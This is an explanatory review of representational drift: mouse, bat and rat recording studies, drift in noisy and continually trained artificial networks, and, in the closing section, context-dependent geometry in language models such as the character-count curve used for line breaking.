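Most researchers no longer assume that every neuron keeps a fixed role, but they disagree about what the changes mean. In 2026, Peters and colleagues proposed that the cortex stays stable by preserving the relations between activity patterns. They also found that when one cortical area changed more than its usual rate predicted, the others tended to as well, which suggests that a common process affects them all.

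The 2025 article *Wider Than the Sky* treats the changing code in piriform cortex as a flexible strategy suited to unpredictable odours. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) are more cautious about the visual findings, because people's eye movements over the same pictures also change across weeks. They regard both the cause of drift and how the brain copes with it as unresolved.

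## Experiments that separate drift from changes in behaviour, experience and measurement

An animal can perform a familiar task equally well for a month while it runs faster, looks elsewhere or becomes less alert. Its surroundings and the microscope's view of its neurons may also change slightly from day to day. Any of these changes can make recordings from two days less alike, even if every neuron still responds to the same things in the same way.

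### Arousal and running

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, reanalysed public electrode recordings from mice that watched a 30-second film in two blocks more than an hour apart. Responses in visual cortex were more alike within a block than between blocks, which earlier researchers had interpreted as drift. But responses drifted most in mice whose pupil size, a sign of arousal, changed most between blocks, and stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour hardly changed. If the passing of time had caused the drop in similarity, the second group should have shown it too. Sadeh and Clopath attribute "a significant fraction" of the apparent drift in these recordings to behaviour.

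Arousal could amplify a neuron's response to the film or add activity unrelated to it. If it amplified the response, the neurons that responded most reliably to the film should have been the most sensitive to arousal. Sadeh and Clopath found no such relationship, which favours added activity. Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes per second while the mouse sits still and 15 while it runs, whatever is on the screen. If the mouse runs for 20% of the first block and 60% of the second, the neuron's average rate rises from 7 to 11 spikes per second. Running affects the neuron in the same way in both blocks, but the rise would look like drift in an analysis that included only the film.

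Neurons in the hippocampus had no reliable response to the film, yet the similarity of their activity also fell between blocks. By the usual measure, neurons can therefore appear to have a drifting code for the film when they have no code for it.

Behaviour may also help explain why Marks and Goard found more drift for a natural film than for striped gratings. In Sadeh and Clopath's data, pupil size and running increased between blocks of the film but not significantly between blocks of gratings. But average activity was more stable for gratings than for the film even when behaviour hardly changed, so behaviour is probably only part of the explanation. Data from two blocks on one day cannot show whether a code changes gradually over weeks, and Sadeh and Clopath do not rule out slower changes in the circuit.

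### Bats that repeat their flights

Egyptian fruit bats fly the same routes repeatedly, so experimenters can compare neural activity during nearly identical movements. In *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022) imaged 562 hippocampal cells in seven bats that flew around a room to collect fruit from feeders. Cameras tracked each bat's position to the millimetre. About 73% of the 4,731 flights followed a path that the bat used repeatedly.

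Most neurons kept their tuning when Liberti and colleagues compared bats' flights along the same path. The average correlation between a neuron's activity on different days fell by 0.02 per day. To test whether small changes in flight could account for this decline, they used the bats' actual flight paths to simulate neurons whose preferred places never moved. The simulated neurons showed a similar decline. The match was only qualitative, so some real drift could remain, but drift is not needed to explain the data.

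Two of the bats also flew with the lights on for 20 minutes, off for 20 and on again for 20. They used different paths in the dark, and in maps built from all the flights, the neurons appeared to change their preferred places. When the researchers compared only the paths that a bat flew in both conditions, tuning was as stable between light and dark as within either one. Simulated neurons with fixed preferred places reproduced the apparent change when the researchers included all the flights.

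### Rats that press a lever

In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system* (2022), Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues recorded neurons continuously for weeks in six rats, three in motor cortex and three in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that helps control learned movements. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and kept to it.

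The researchers measured how each neuron's activity during the task correlated between pairs of days and fitted an exponential decline to the correlations, as Peters and colleagues did for mouse cortex. They then examined whether changes in the rats' forelimb movements could explain the decline.

| | Striatum | Motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Median time constant of the decline | 87 days | 29 days |
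| Time constant extrapolated to long recordings | 103 days | 75 days |
| Correlation between daily changes in activity and in movement | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Same correlation in simulated neurons with a fixed relationship to movement | 0.38 | 0.22 |

In two weeks, the correlation falls to about 62% of its starting value with a time constant of 29 days, and to 83% with one of 75 days. Jensen and colleagues argue that short recordings make neurons look less stable than they are, because hunger, attention and hormone levels fluctuate around an average. A rat that grows hungrier for four days and then recovers may show a steady change in neural activity over those four days but none over a month. In support of this, the correlation tended to decline more slowly for neurons they recorded for longer. But the longest recordings lasted about six weeks, so the time constants of 75 and 103 days are extrapolations.

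The rats' movements also changed slightly over the weeks, although their performance on the task stayed the same. Neural activity changed more on days when movement changed more. This link was about as strong in simulated neurons whose activity depended on movement in a fixed way, so most of the remaining drift may reflect changes in movement.

This does not show that behaviour caused the neural changes. Jensen and colleagues point out that if the surroundings stay the same, a lasting change in movement must ultimately come from the brain. If drift in the circuit altered the movement, it would produce the same correlation. The findings are therefore better evidence of a stable relationship between activity and movement than of an unchanging circuit.

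Gallego and colleagues found stable shared patterns by aligning recordings from different days. If neurons exchange roles while their shared patterns persist, alignment should increase the similarity between days. It did not in the rats, which suggests that stable individual neurons could explain Gallego and colleagues' result.

### The same surroundings every day

After the first reports of drift in the hippocampus, some scientists suspected that smells or sounds had changed between sessions, Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* reports. Climer and colleagues (2025) tested this with mice that ran on a treadmill through a virtual world. According to Simmons (2025), in *Memories Of Places "Drift" In The Brain*, five monitors displayed the same track each day, and a nose cone delivered air with a constant pine scent. White noise covered other sounds, and the nose cone and water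 supply stayed in the same positions.

The researchers identified 391 place cells in six mice on the first day. Only 164 (42%) had the same place fields on the fifth day. Daniel Dombeck, the senior author, had expected the hippocampus to be more stable when both the surroundings and the mice's behaviour were highly reproducible, but he told Simmons that these controls did not change the rate of drift. Comparing the rates with and without the controls is more informative than the 42% figure, because some cells might fail to show the same field twice even within a day.

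Drift therefore occurs in the mouse hippocampus even when the surroundings stay constant, but the experiment does not identify its cause. More excitable neurons were more likely to keep their fields, although this does not explain why excitability differs between neurons or why the rest drift. A mouse's motivation and attention can also change in a constant environment.

In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited granule cells, which lie upstream of the place cells, while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. This markedly reduced drift in the place cells, so random changes within those cells alone are unlikely to explain most of the drift.

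### Elapsed time and experience

In most long-term experiments, mice visit the same place at regular intervals, so the number of visits rises with elapsed time. Lee and Brandon (2023) discuss two studies of the hippocampus, by Geva and colleagues (2023) and Khatib and colleagues (2023), that separated the number of visits from elapsed time.

Geva and colleagues had mice visit one environment every two days and another every four. This makes it possible to match either the elapsed time or the number of visits:

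| Comparison | Days elapsed | Further visits |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent environment, day 0 and day 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Infrequent environment, day 0 and day 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Infrequent environment, day 0 and day 8 | 8 | 2 |

If drift depends only on time, the representations of both environments should drift by the same amount over four days. If it depends only on experience, the representation of the less frequently visited environment should take eight days to drift as much as the other does in four.

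Geva and colleagues found that changes in how active the neurons were mostly followed elapsed time and were shared across environments, whereas changes in where the neurons fired mostly followed experience and were specific to one environment. A single drift rate would combine these two processes.

Khatib and colleagues varied experience within a day by having mice run along two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time. Place cells drifted more when the mice spent more time running, regardless of the total time between visits. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding about where neurons fire. It is less clear how it fits with GoodSmith and colleagues' finding that drift is concentrated around transitions between episodes, since one might expect drift that depends on running time to build up steadily.

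Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv, in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, report that novel experiences elsewhere slow down drift in a familiar place. A leading theory predicts the opposite. It attributes drift to continued learning, because the same neurons take part in many memories and learning something new can alter the old ones.

Experience has different effects in other brain areas. In piriform cortex, smelling an odour every day roughly halves the rate at which the neural response to it drifts, as Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) note in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*. In the medial prefrontal cortex of mice, *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports that neurons changed as much during a week without the task as during a week of daily sessions. The researchers concluded that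 elapsed time caused the changes. But the changes were small in both cases, so a modest effect of experience might have been hard to detect.

### Lost and mismatched cells

A cell may disappear from a recording because it has fallen silent or because the microscope has moved. In mouse striatum, *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons* found an overlap of only 34% between the cells identified in any two sessions. The overlap was 36% after about a week and 33% after a month. If neurons had steadily dropped out of the active population, the overlap should have kept falling. Most of the loss probably occurs because the set of cells active enough to detect varies from session to session.

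Liberti and colleagues checked by eye whether the bats' neurons disappeared. In the clearest images, they labelled 1,038 well-separated cells and could see 97.4% of them in adjacent sessions. Their software lost track of about 2% of cells per day, mostly because the cells' images gradually faded. The researchers attribute this fading to small shifts in the plane of focus. An analysis that treated every lost cell as silent would therefore overestimate drift.

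Matching the wrong cells across days also looks like drift. Suppose the true correlation between two days is 0.8, but a quarter of the matched pairs are different neurons with unrelated activity. The average measured correlation would be 0.6. If mismatches become more common as sessions get farther apart, the measured correlation will keep falling even though the neurons have not changed.

The striatum researchers tested whether the software had often confused neighbouring cells by replacing one cell in each matched pair with its closest neighbour. If such errors were common, the swapped pairs should have been about as similar as the original ones. The original pairs were more similar, which supports the matching, although this test alone does not give the exact error rate.

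*Chronic stability of single-channel neurophysiological correlates of gross and fine reaching movements* cites work in people and other primates in which fewer than 40% of single units recorded with electrodes remained stable for 15 days. Firing rates and the size of recorded spikes can change within a day. If some of a neuron's spikes become too small to detect, its recorded firing rate will fall even if its true rate is constant.

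### The within-day baseline

A correlation between two days means little without the correlation within each day. Suppose two laboratories both find a correlation of 0.6 between Monday and Friday:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two sets of trials from the same day | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between Monday and Friday | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Representational drift index | 0.2 | 0 |

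Laboratory A found a large change, but Laboratory B found none, because its recordings from different days are as similar to each other as two sets of trials from the same day.

Noise alone can produce laboratory B's result. If a population's response has a variance of S across stimuli and each measurement adds independent noise with a variance of N, two measurements of an unchanged code will have a correlation of

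$$r = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

With S = 3 and N = 2, the correlation is 0.6. Averaging ten trials reduces the noise variance to 0.2 and raises the correlation to 0.94. Comparisons within and between days therefore need the same number of trials.

Recording quality can also decline. If the within-day correlation is 0.9 on the first day and 0.4 a month later, the best baseline for an unchanged code is the square root of their product, which is 0.6. Using only the first day's 0.9 would make the loss of signal look like drift.

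Jensen and colleagues compared rats' neural activity across days as the animals shook themselves like wet dogs, which they did about 50 times a day. The correlations were lower than for lever pressing but declined very slowly. A low correlation between any two days could easily have suggested drift, but the full series showed that it came mostly from variation between individual shakes.

The baseline should also include change during a session, which Raju measured by comparing early and late trials. Sadeh and Clopath point out that an earlier analysis of similar visual data found about as much drift within a day as over several days. Without comparing early and late recordings from the same day, researchers might attribute changes that occur within an hour to processes that take a week.

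### Remaining evidence in each brain area

The evidence for drift is strong in the mouse hippocampus, where drift persisted in steady surroundings and depended on both time and experience. Bats showed little sign of it. Liberti and colleagues suggest that mice may have a less stable hippocampal code than bats, or that their movements vary more. Dombeck found that reproducible behaviour did not slow the drift, which counts somewhat against the explanation based on movement. However, running on a treadmill differs from free flight in many ways.

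In motor areas, practised movements seem to involve mostly stable neurons, with slow changes that largely follow changes in the movement, but some results conflict with this. *Emergence of Task-Related Motor Cortical Dysfunction in Mice with Progressive Parkinsonism* classified neurons by whether their activity rose or fell during movement. In healthy mice, only 4% of neurons whose activity rose and 10% of those whose activity fell kept their category at three or more ages between 14 and 20 weeks. The threshold between categories can exaggerate drift, as it can in counts of place fields. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, a review, describes similar disagreements among monkey studies and warns that measurement noise strongly affects estimates of a neuron's preferred direction.

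Drift varies across sensory areas. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* describes orientation tuning in visual cortex and touch responses in barrel cortex, which processes whisker signals, as fairly stable. In auditory cortex, spontaneous activity becomes steadily less similar over days. Drift in responses to natural films is harder to interpret because behaviour accounts for much of the change over an hour. Sadeh and Clopath also note that, in Marks and Goard's experiment, mice whose pupils shrank more over the weeks showed more drift. It is still unknown how much drift would remain over weeks if arousal were constant.

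Some of the strongest evidence for drift outside the hippocampus comes from piriform cortex. Schoonover and colleagues found that neurons' responses to odours changed almost completely over a month but were very consistent within a day, so unreliable responses cannot explain the change. Behaviour might still contribute. Sadeh and Clopath suggest that mice may sniff differently as they lose interest in familiar odours, which would change the signals reaching the cortex. Experimenters could test this by comparing responses only on trials with similar sniffing.

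## Drift in model networks during continued learning

In an animal, drift is hard to separate from changes in alertness, movement or recording quality. Researchers can give an artificial network exactly the same inputs each time, record every unit without error and continue training long after performance has levelled off. If the internal activity still changes, the weights must have changed.

### Different networks with the same output

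Consider a network with two layers of weights and no other operations. The first layer, A, turns an input x into hidden activity, and the second, B, turns the hidden activity into an output:

$$y = BAx$$

Now choose any invertible matrix R, which means that another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo its effect. Replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹:

$$y = (BR^{-1})(RA)x = BAx$$

The hidden activity changes from Ax to RAx, but the output stays the same for every input. There are infinitely many choices of R, so infinitely many networks behave identically.

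Suppose a network copies two inputs to two outputs, and A and B both start as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Let R be a rotation by about 53°:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Hidden activity | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Output | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

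Before the change, a researcher could perfectly decode the sign of the first input from the sign of the first hidden unit. After the change, this decoder gets the input (1, 2) wrong. If the inputs point equally often in every direction, it gets about 30% of them wrong, and after a 90° rotation it would do no better than chance. The network's own output is unaffected because B changed along with A. A decoder fitted to the new activity would again have perfect accuracy.

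Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, point out that R must then be a rotation or reflection. In the example, doubling the hidden activity and halving B would keep the output the same but raise the penalty from 4 to 8.5. Rotations and reflections preserve the distances between activity patterns, and drift approximately preserved these distances in the cortical areas that Peters and colleagues recorded.

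### Noise in the synapses

Drift is possible because many settings of a network's weights solve the task equally well, but something still has to move the network from one to another. The network's error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. The equally good solutions form the floor of a valley. Training corrects the weights when noise pushes them up the valley walls, but not when it moves them along the floor, so small steps along the floor accumulate.

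In *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023) added noise to networks whose learning rules use only information available at each synapse. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. Anti-Hebbian learning strengthens inhibition between output neurons that are active together, which makes them less likely to all respond alike. The networks learned to give similar inputs similar activity patterns. Rotating all the patterns together preserves their similarities, so every rotation is an equally good solution.

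With random noise in every weight update, the patterns rotated together like a rigid body, at a rate of roughly

$$D \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i^2}$$

where η is the learning rate, σ² is the strength of the noise, and λ_i is the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction that the network represents. A direction with half the variance contributes four times as much drift. Noise alone was not enough, however. Activity stayed stable in a noisy network that had to find each principal component separately, a task without this freedom to rotate.

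Qin and colleagues prevented negative activity, which ruled out general rotations but still allowed neurons to exchange roles. The neurons developed place fields that wandered over time, while the share of active neurons stayed constant. Strongly tuned neurons drifted more slowly than weakly tuned ones. Neighbouring fields tended to shift in the same direction, and distant fields in opposite directions.

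Qin and colleagues found the same pattern of shifts in hippocampal recordings from 13 mice. Place fields that drifted independently would not shift in this correlated way, so the place cells seem to drift in a coordinated way. Neighbouring fields might also move together because a mouse changed its behaviour, for example by running along part of the track differently, and the comparison with independent movement does not rule this out. The basic model loses its place fields quickly if its synapses keep changing between sessions. The researchers had to add a slower rate of forgetting to match animals that remember a task after weeks without practice.

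### Comparing kinds of noise

In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken and colleagues asked which kind of noise produces drift most like that in mouse visual cortex. They trained networks to classify small photographs until accuracy levelled off, then continued training with noise in the last hidden layer. They tested adding random numbers to the units' activity or to the weight updates, multiplying activity by random numbers, and temporarily removing random weights or units, a common training technique called dropout.

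In the mice, neural responses changed most along the directions in which responses to the same stimulus already varied most. The change usually reduced activity along those directions, so the most active neurons became less active. Networks with dropout of units reproduced this pattern best. Networks with noise in the weight updates, the closest equivalent to Qin and colleagues' model, matched it less well. Without added noise, the networks hardly drifted.

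The resemblance is only qualitative, and the researchers had tuned the strength of each kind of noise to fit the mouse data. A classifier could perfectly distinguish network activity from two points in training, but it distinguished the mice's sessions with only 68% accuracy in one dataset and 74% in another. The difference between a mouse's sessions also hardly grew with the time between them, which ranged from one to nine days, so some of that difference may be day-to-day fluctuation rather than gradual drift.

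In this study, decoders fitted to different sessions of mice watching a film pointed in directions 57° apart on average, yet each worked almost as well on the other session. A decoder does not have to point in exactly the best direction when many neurons separate two groups of responses clearly. Turning the decoders by the same angle in random directions reduced accuracy only slightly more than switching sessions did.

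In the artificial networks, the output weights turned by just 2.6° during five passes through the training data. Drift was almost perpendicular to these weights, but a random direction in such a large state space would be about as close to perpendicular. The network therefore did not need a special mechanism to keep drift in the weights' null space and protect its output.

### Noise from the training examples

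Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch to reduce the error on it. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov showed that the random choice of examples is enough to cause drift. They trained a network with weight decay to copy its inputs through a larger hidden layer. At the best solution, weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly, while each example strengthens the weights it uses. These effects cancel on average but not for any single example.

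An individual example therefore pushes the weights up the side of the valley, and only from there can the next example move them a little along the floor. For random inputs with n equal and independent dimensions, the resulting drift rate is

$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4(n-1)(n+2)}{16(1-\gamma)}$$

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving the learning rate cuts the drift per update to an eighth, which may help explain why Aitken and colleagues saw so little drift without added noise.

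The model predicts that the representation of a frequent stimulus drifts more slowly than those of rarer ones. If one stimulus makes up half of the examples, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formulas for networks with many inputs imply that its representation drifts at about 46% of the rate of the others. This resembles the finding in piriform cortex that daily exposure to an odour roughly halves drift. However, the same formulas imply that the representations of both frequent and rare stimuli drift faster than they would if no stimulus were especially frequent. The model therefore explains why representations of familiar odours drift more slowly than those of unfamiliar ones, but not why more exposure would slow drift in absolute terms.

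### Irrelevant inputs

Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, showed this most simply in a network that uses Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule that finds the directions in which inputs vary most. Let x∥ be the part of an input along those directions and x⊥ the part the network ignores. Once learning is complete, an example changes the weights W by

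$$\Delta W = \eta W x_{\parallel}x_{\perp}^{T}$$

The change is zero if either part is missing. An animal that learned this way would adjust its synapses only when a relevant odour arrived together with background smells.

If each relevant dimension has a variance of 1 and each irrelevant one a much smaller variance λ⊥, the drift rate is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\lambda_\perp^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m)$$

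where n is the number of input dimensions and m is the number the network represents. More represented dimensions give the activity more room to rotate but leave fewer irrelevant dimensions to disturb it. With 20 input dimensions, the product (m − 1)(n − m) is 18 when m is 2, reaches 90 when m is 10 or 11, and falls to zero when m is 20. Pashakhanloo found a similar rise and fall with images of handwritten digits. In all four types of network he studied, drift sped up when the irrelevant inputs became more variable or gained dimensions.

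Random synaptic noise would leave a different signature in the Oja network:

| | Synaptic noise | Irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in different directions | Equally fast | Usually faster in some than in others |
| Effect of representing more dimensions | Faster drift | Faster drift at first, then slower |
| Effect of more variable irrelevant inputs | None | Faster drift |

Pashakhanloo knew of no experiment that had directly tested the effect of irrelevant inputs, and suggested having animals pick out an odour while experimenters vary the number and strength of distracting odours. In their review *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) contrast his result with Elyasaf and colleagues' finding that novel experiences elsewhere slow drift in a familiar place. The two results don't directly conflict, because the irrelevant inputs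 in Pashakhanloo's model occur in the same setting as the task.

Evidence from mouse visual cortex suggests that learning may steer drift without being its main source. Bauer and colleagues fitted mice with goggles that restricted their vision to a narrow range of orientations. This changed the direction in which neurons' preferred orientations drifted, but not how far. In the researchers' model, synapses change mostly by themselves, and normal visual experience counteracts those changes through Hebbian learning. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a proposal by Devalle and colleagues that drift is unavoidable because storing new memories keeps overwriting synapses.

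### Drift towards sparser activity

In the models described so far, a network drifts among equally good solutions without favouring any of them. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, argue that drift can have a preferred direction. Implicit regularisation is a tendency of training to favour certain solutions even though the stated objective does not reward them. Here, noise pushes the network towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect performance.

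They illustrate this with two weights, x and y, and an error of (xy)². The error is zero for any value of x as long as y is zero. Suppose x is 3 and noise moves y to 0.1. Gradient descent then follows

$$-\nabla(xy)^2 = (-2xy^2,\,-2x^2y) = (-0.06,\,-1.8)$$

Most of this step returns y towards zero, but a small part reduces x. The step would have reduced x by the same amount if noise had moved y to −0.1 instead, so x tends to fall over many steps. As x falls from 3 to 1, the valley's curvature, 2x², falls from 18 to 2.

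Ratzon and colleagues trained a network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. Many hidden units became tuned to position. Long after performance had levelled off, more and more units fell silent, while the remaining ones carried more information about position. Small changes to a silent unit's input weights don't affect the output, so silencing units makes the solution flatter.

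Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and noise, and nearly all showed rapid learning followed by slow, directed drift. Ordinary gradient descent without noise produced no further change after learning. When they ran Qin and colleagues' published code, units fell silent in that network too, before it reached the steady state that Qin and colleagues had studied. They therefore distinguish three overlapping phases: learning the task, directed drift towards flatter solutions, and undirected drift among the flattest ones.

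Four hippocampal datasets, three from mice and one from rats, agree with the prediction. As the animals became familiar with a new or fairly new environment, over periods from 200 minutes to 11 days, fewer cells were active or had place fields, and the average cell carried more information about position. Neither measure changed steadily in a fifth dataset, from mice that already had six to nine days of experience. Two of the four datasets were recorded with electrodes, which can lose cells over time, but lost cells alone would not explain why the remaining cells became more informative. Animals may also behave differently as a place becomes familiar, and that might explain it.

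### Networks that learn one task after another

In most of these models, a network keeps practising one task. Si and Qin instead trained networks on a series of tasks in a study from August 2026. An image network learned 100 categories in 20 tasks of five categories each. A recurrent network with 256 units learned 18 tasks modelled on experiments in memory, decision-making and matching. The researchers trained ten networks for each condition and compared four ways of learning new tasks in the image networks:

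| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Trains only on the new task | Earlier tasks are quickly lost |
| Weight anchoring | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | Activity barely changes, but later tasks are learned poorly |
| Output matching | Keeps answers for old categories close to those of a saved copy | Intermediate drift and retention |
| Replay | Mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into training | Best overall retention, with steady drift |

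Replay also worked in the recurrent networks, where accuracy on nearly every earlier task stayed at 95% or more. Meanwhile, the correlation between the first task's activity at two checkpoints fell to 0.59 when the checkpoints were 17 tasks apart. The average activity of units was more stable than its timing within a trial, with correlations of about 0.63 and 0.43.

In the image networks with replay, relations between images were more stable than the activity for each image. Si and Qin measured these relations with centred kernel alignment, which compares tables of similarities between images and ignores rotations. A score of 1 means the relations are identical. In the three later stages of the network, the score was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints and about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. In the first stage, it was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints.

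### Whether drift can reveal the learning rule

Ratzon and colleagues suggest that researchers could infer a network's learning rule from how its activity drifts. Si and Qin's results offer some support, since different training methods produced very different amounts of drift. But Si and Qin call the comparison qualitative because they did not match the methods for retention, new learning or total change in the weights. Weaker anchoring might have produced drift much like that of another method.

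They also varied the amount of drift within replay by adding a penalty for changes in the first task's activity. Drift decreased as the penalty grew. An observer who saw only the activity might mistake heavily penalised replay for weight anchoring.

The pattern of drift is also an ambiguous sign of its cause. Synaptic noise produces equally fast drift in every direction in the Oja network, but in Qin and colleagues' network the speed depends on the variance of the inputs. Synaptic noise, random training examples and irrelevant inputs can all rotate activity while preserving the relations within it, so finding such a rotation in a brain is weak evidence for any one of them. Experiments that change one suspected cause at a time, as Bauer and colleagues did with goggles, would be more informative.

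### Use or by-product

Dropout helps artificial networks handle new examples, partly because it keeps them from relying too heavily on a few units. Aitken and colleagues suggest that a similar process might help the brain, and that turnover could free neurons for new memories. Drift in mice resembles drift in networks with dropout, but this does not show that mice gain these benefits. In Ratzon and colleagues' model, the network moves toward flatter solutions, which better withstand random changes in the weights. This suggests a different advantage, but drift continues even after the network has reached the flattest solutions.

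The most direct evidence that drift helps later learning comes from Si and Qin, who added a penalty on drift to replay. Strong penalties preserved accuracy on the first task but reduced accuracy on new ones. The penalty may have interfered with learning in other ways, though, and a better-designed one might suppress drift with less loss of accuracy on new tasks. Si and Qin accept that drift could either support new learning or simply accompany the weight changes that new learning requires.

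Van der Veldt and colleagues favour the view that drift is a by-product. They argue that replay and output matching allow drift, but that drift does not obviously help these methods preserve old skills. They also discuss loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to become worse at learning after training on many tasks. Engineers can counter it by resetting some weights or adding noise, which would probably also change the activity for old tasks. If replay preserved performance on those tasks, the network would drift, but its continued ability to learn would come from the resets or noise rather than from drift. To settle the question, researchers would need networks that drift by different amounts but match in retention, new learning and total weight change.

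### How downstream neurons could keep up

During training, an error signal can adjust a network's later layers as the earlier ones change. Replay provides such a signal for old tasks. In 2022, Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary proposed that neurons could also track a drifting code without an error signal. Their model combines Hebbian learning with homeostasis, which keeps each neuron's overall activity within its usual range.

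Suppose a readout neuron receives input from a group of neurons that fire when an animal faces north, and each day 5% of them stop responding to north and others start. With fixed connections, the readout neuron would lose about half of its useful inputs in two weeks. In Rule and O'Leary's model, the inputs that still work make the readout neuron fire at the right time, and Hebbian learning strengthens its connections from neurons that have newly started firing with them. Homeostasis keeps the total input stable. Connections between readout neurons can correct some of the remaining errors, because the neurons are unlikely to all make the same errors.

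This mechanism works only if drift is gradual. If most of the inputs changed overnight, too few of the original ones would remain to make the readout neuron fire at the right time, and Hebbian learning could strengthen the wrong connections.

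## How language model representations depend on inputs and context

A trained language model has fixed weights, so its activations cannot drift over time the way the responses of a mouse's neurons do, but they still depend on the text. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes the activations for each word from that word and everything before it, so the same word has different activations in different prompts. Researchers who find a ring or a direction in a model's activations therefore have to ask whether they would find it with other inputs, as neuroscientists do when they record a monkey during only one task.

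### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve, one of the best-supported shapes in a language model. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose so that each text fit a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters. The prompt doesn't mention the width, and the model receives the text as a list of numbered tokens (words or pieces of words) with no information about layout. By the third line, it usually predicts the breaks in the right places.

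In one prompt, the last line already has 42 characters out of a limit of 50, and the next word should be "aluminum", which will not fit. To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word. The curve represents the character count, and a similar curve in the activations at each line break represents the line width.

Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, compare the two curves. To simplify, suppose both curves are flat rings on which each character takes up 2°. A count of 42 lies at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. A head that turns the counts by 16° lines these two up, so it responds most strongly when eight characters remain, whatever the width. If the counts lay on a straight line instead, comparing count and width would amount to multiplying them, and the result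 would keep growing rather than peak near the end of the line of text. In the model, the best-matching count and width have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 before a head transforms them and almost 1 afterwards, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

A flat ring would give a blurred signal, because even with only 20 characters on the line, the turned count would be just 44° from the width, a similarity of 0.72. The extra bends in the model's curve make different counts easier to tell apart. The model also combines several heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, but the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes the two.

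Later layers of the model represent the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, using only three dimensions. Its AUROC was 0.91, meaning there is a 91% chance that a randomly chosen place that needs a line break scores higher than one that does not.

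Replacing the activity along the curve changes where the model breaks the line. Removing the curve's subspace seriously harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break, so the subspace has a fairly specific role. The researchers also used their account to find inputs that would cause mistakes. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which in records of code changes can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, so even this well-tested mechanism depends on what else is in the prompt. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

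### The same curve in other models

Six components capture 95% of the variance among 150 averages, one for each character count, not 95% of the variance in the model's activity as a whole. Averaging removes almost everything else that differed between the texts, much as averaging a monkey's neural activity over repeated reaches removes other differences between the reaches. This kind of analysis will therefore make the count look dominant if the model tracks it at all.

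T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on publicly available models, with text wrapped at 150 characters. Linear probes recovered the count with an R² of 0.79 to 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.36 in the much older GPT-2. GPT-2 models also got only 12 to 20% of line breaks right. Model size does not explain the gap, since Pythia-410m got 64% right and the larger GPT-2 XL got 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

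In the three stronger models, the curve completes a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character line width of the prompts. The researchers' choice of width may have set this period, because principal components of smooth data tend to be waves that fit the length of the data, as they are for a random walk. Wrapping the same text at 100 and 200 characters would test this. GPT-2's curve is weaker and less regular, so the analysis does not find an equally clean shape in every model.

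Interventions are better evidence than the period. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents character counts along a helix, with three components accounting for 97% of the variance in the average activations. Removing those components sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

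### Words that a prompt rearranges

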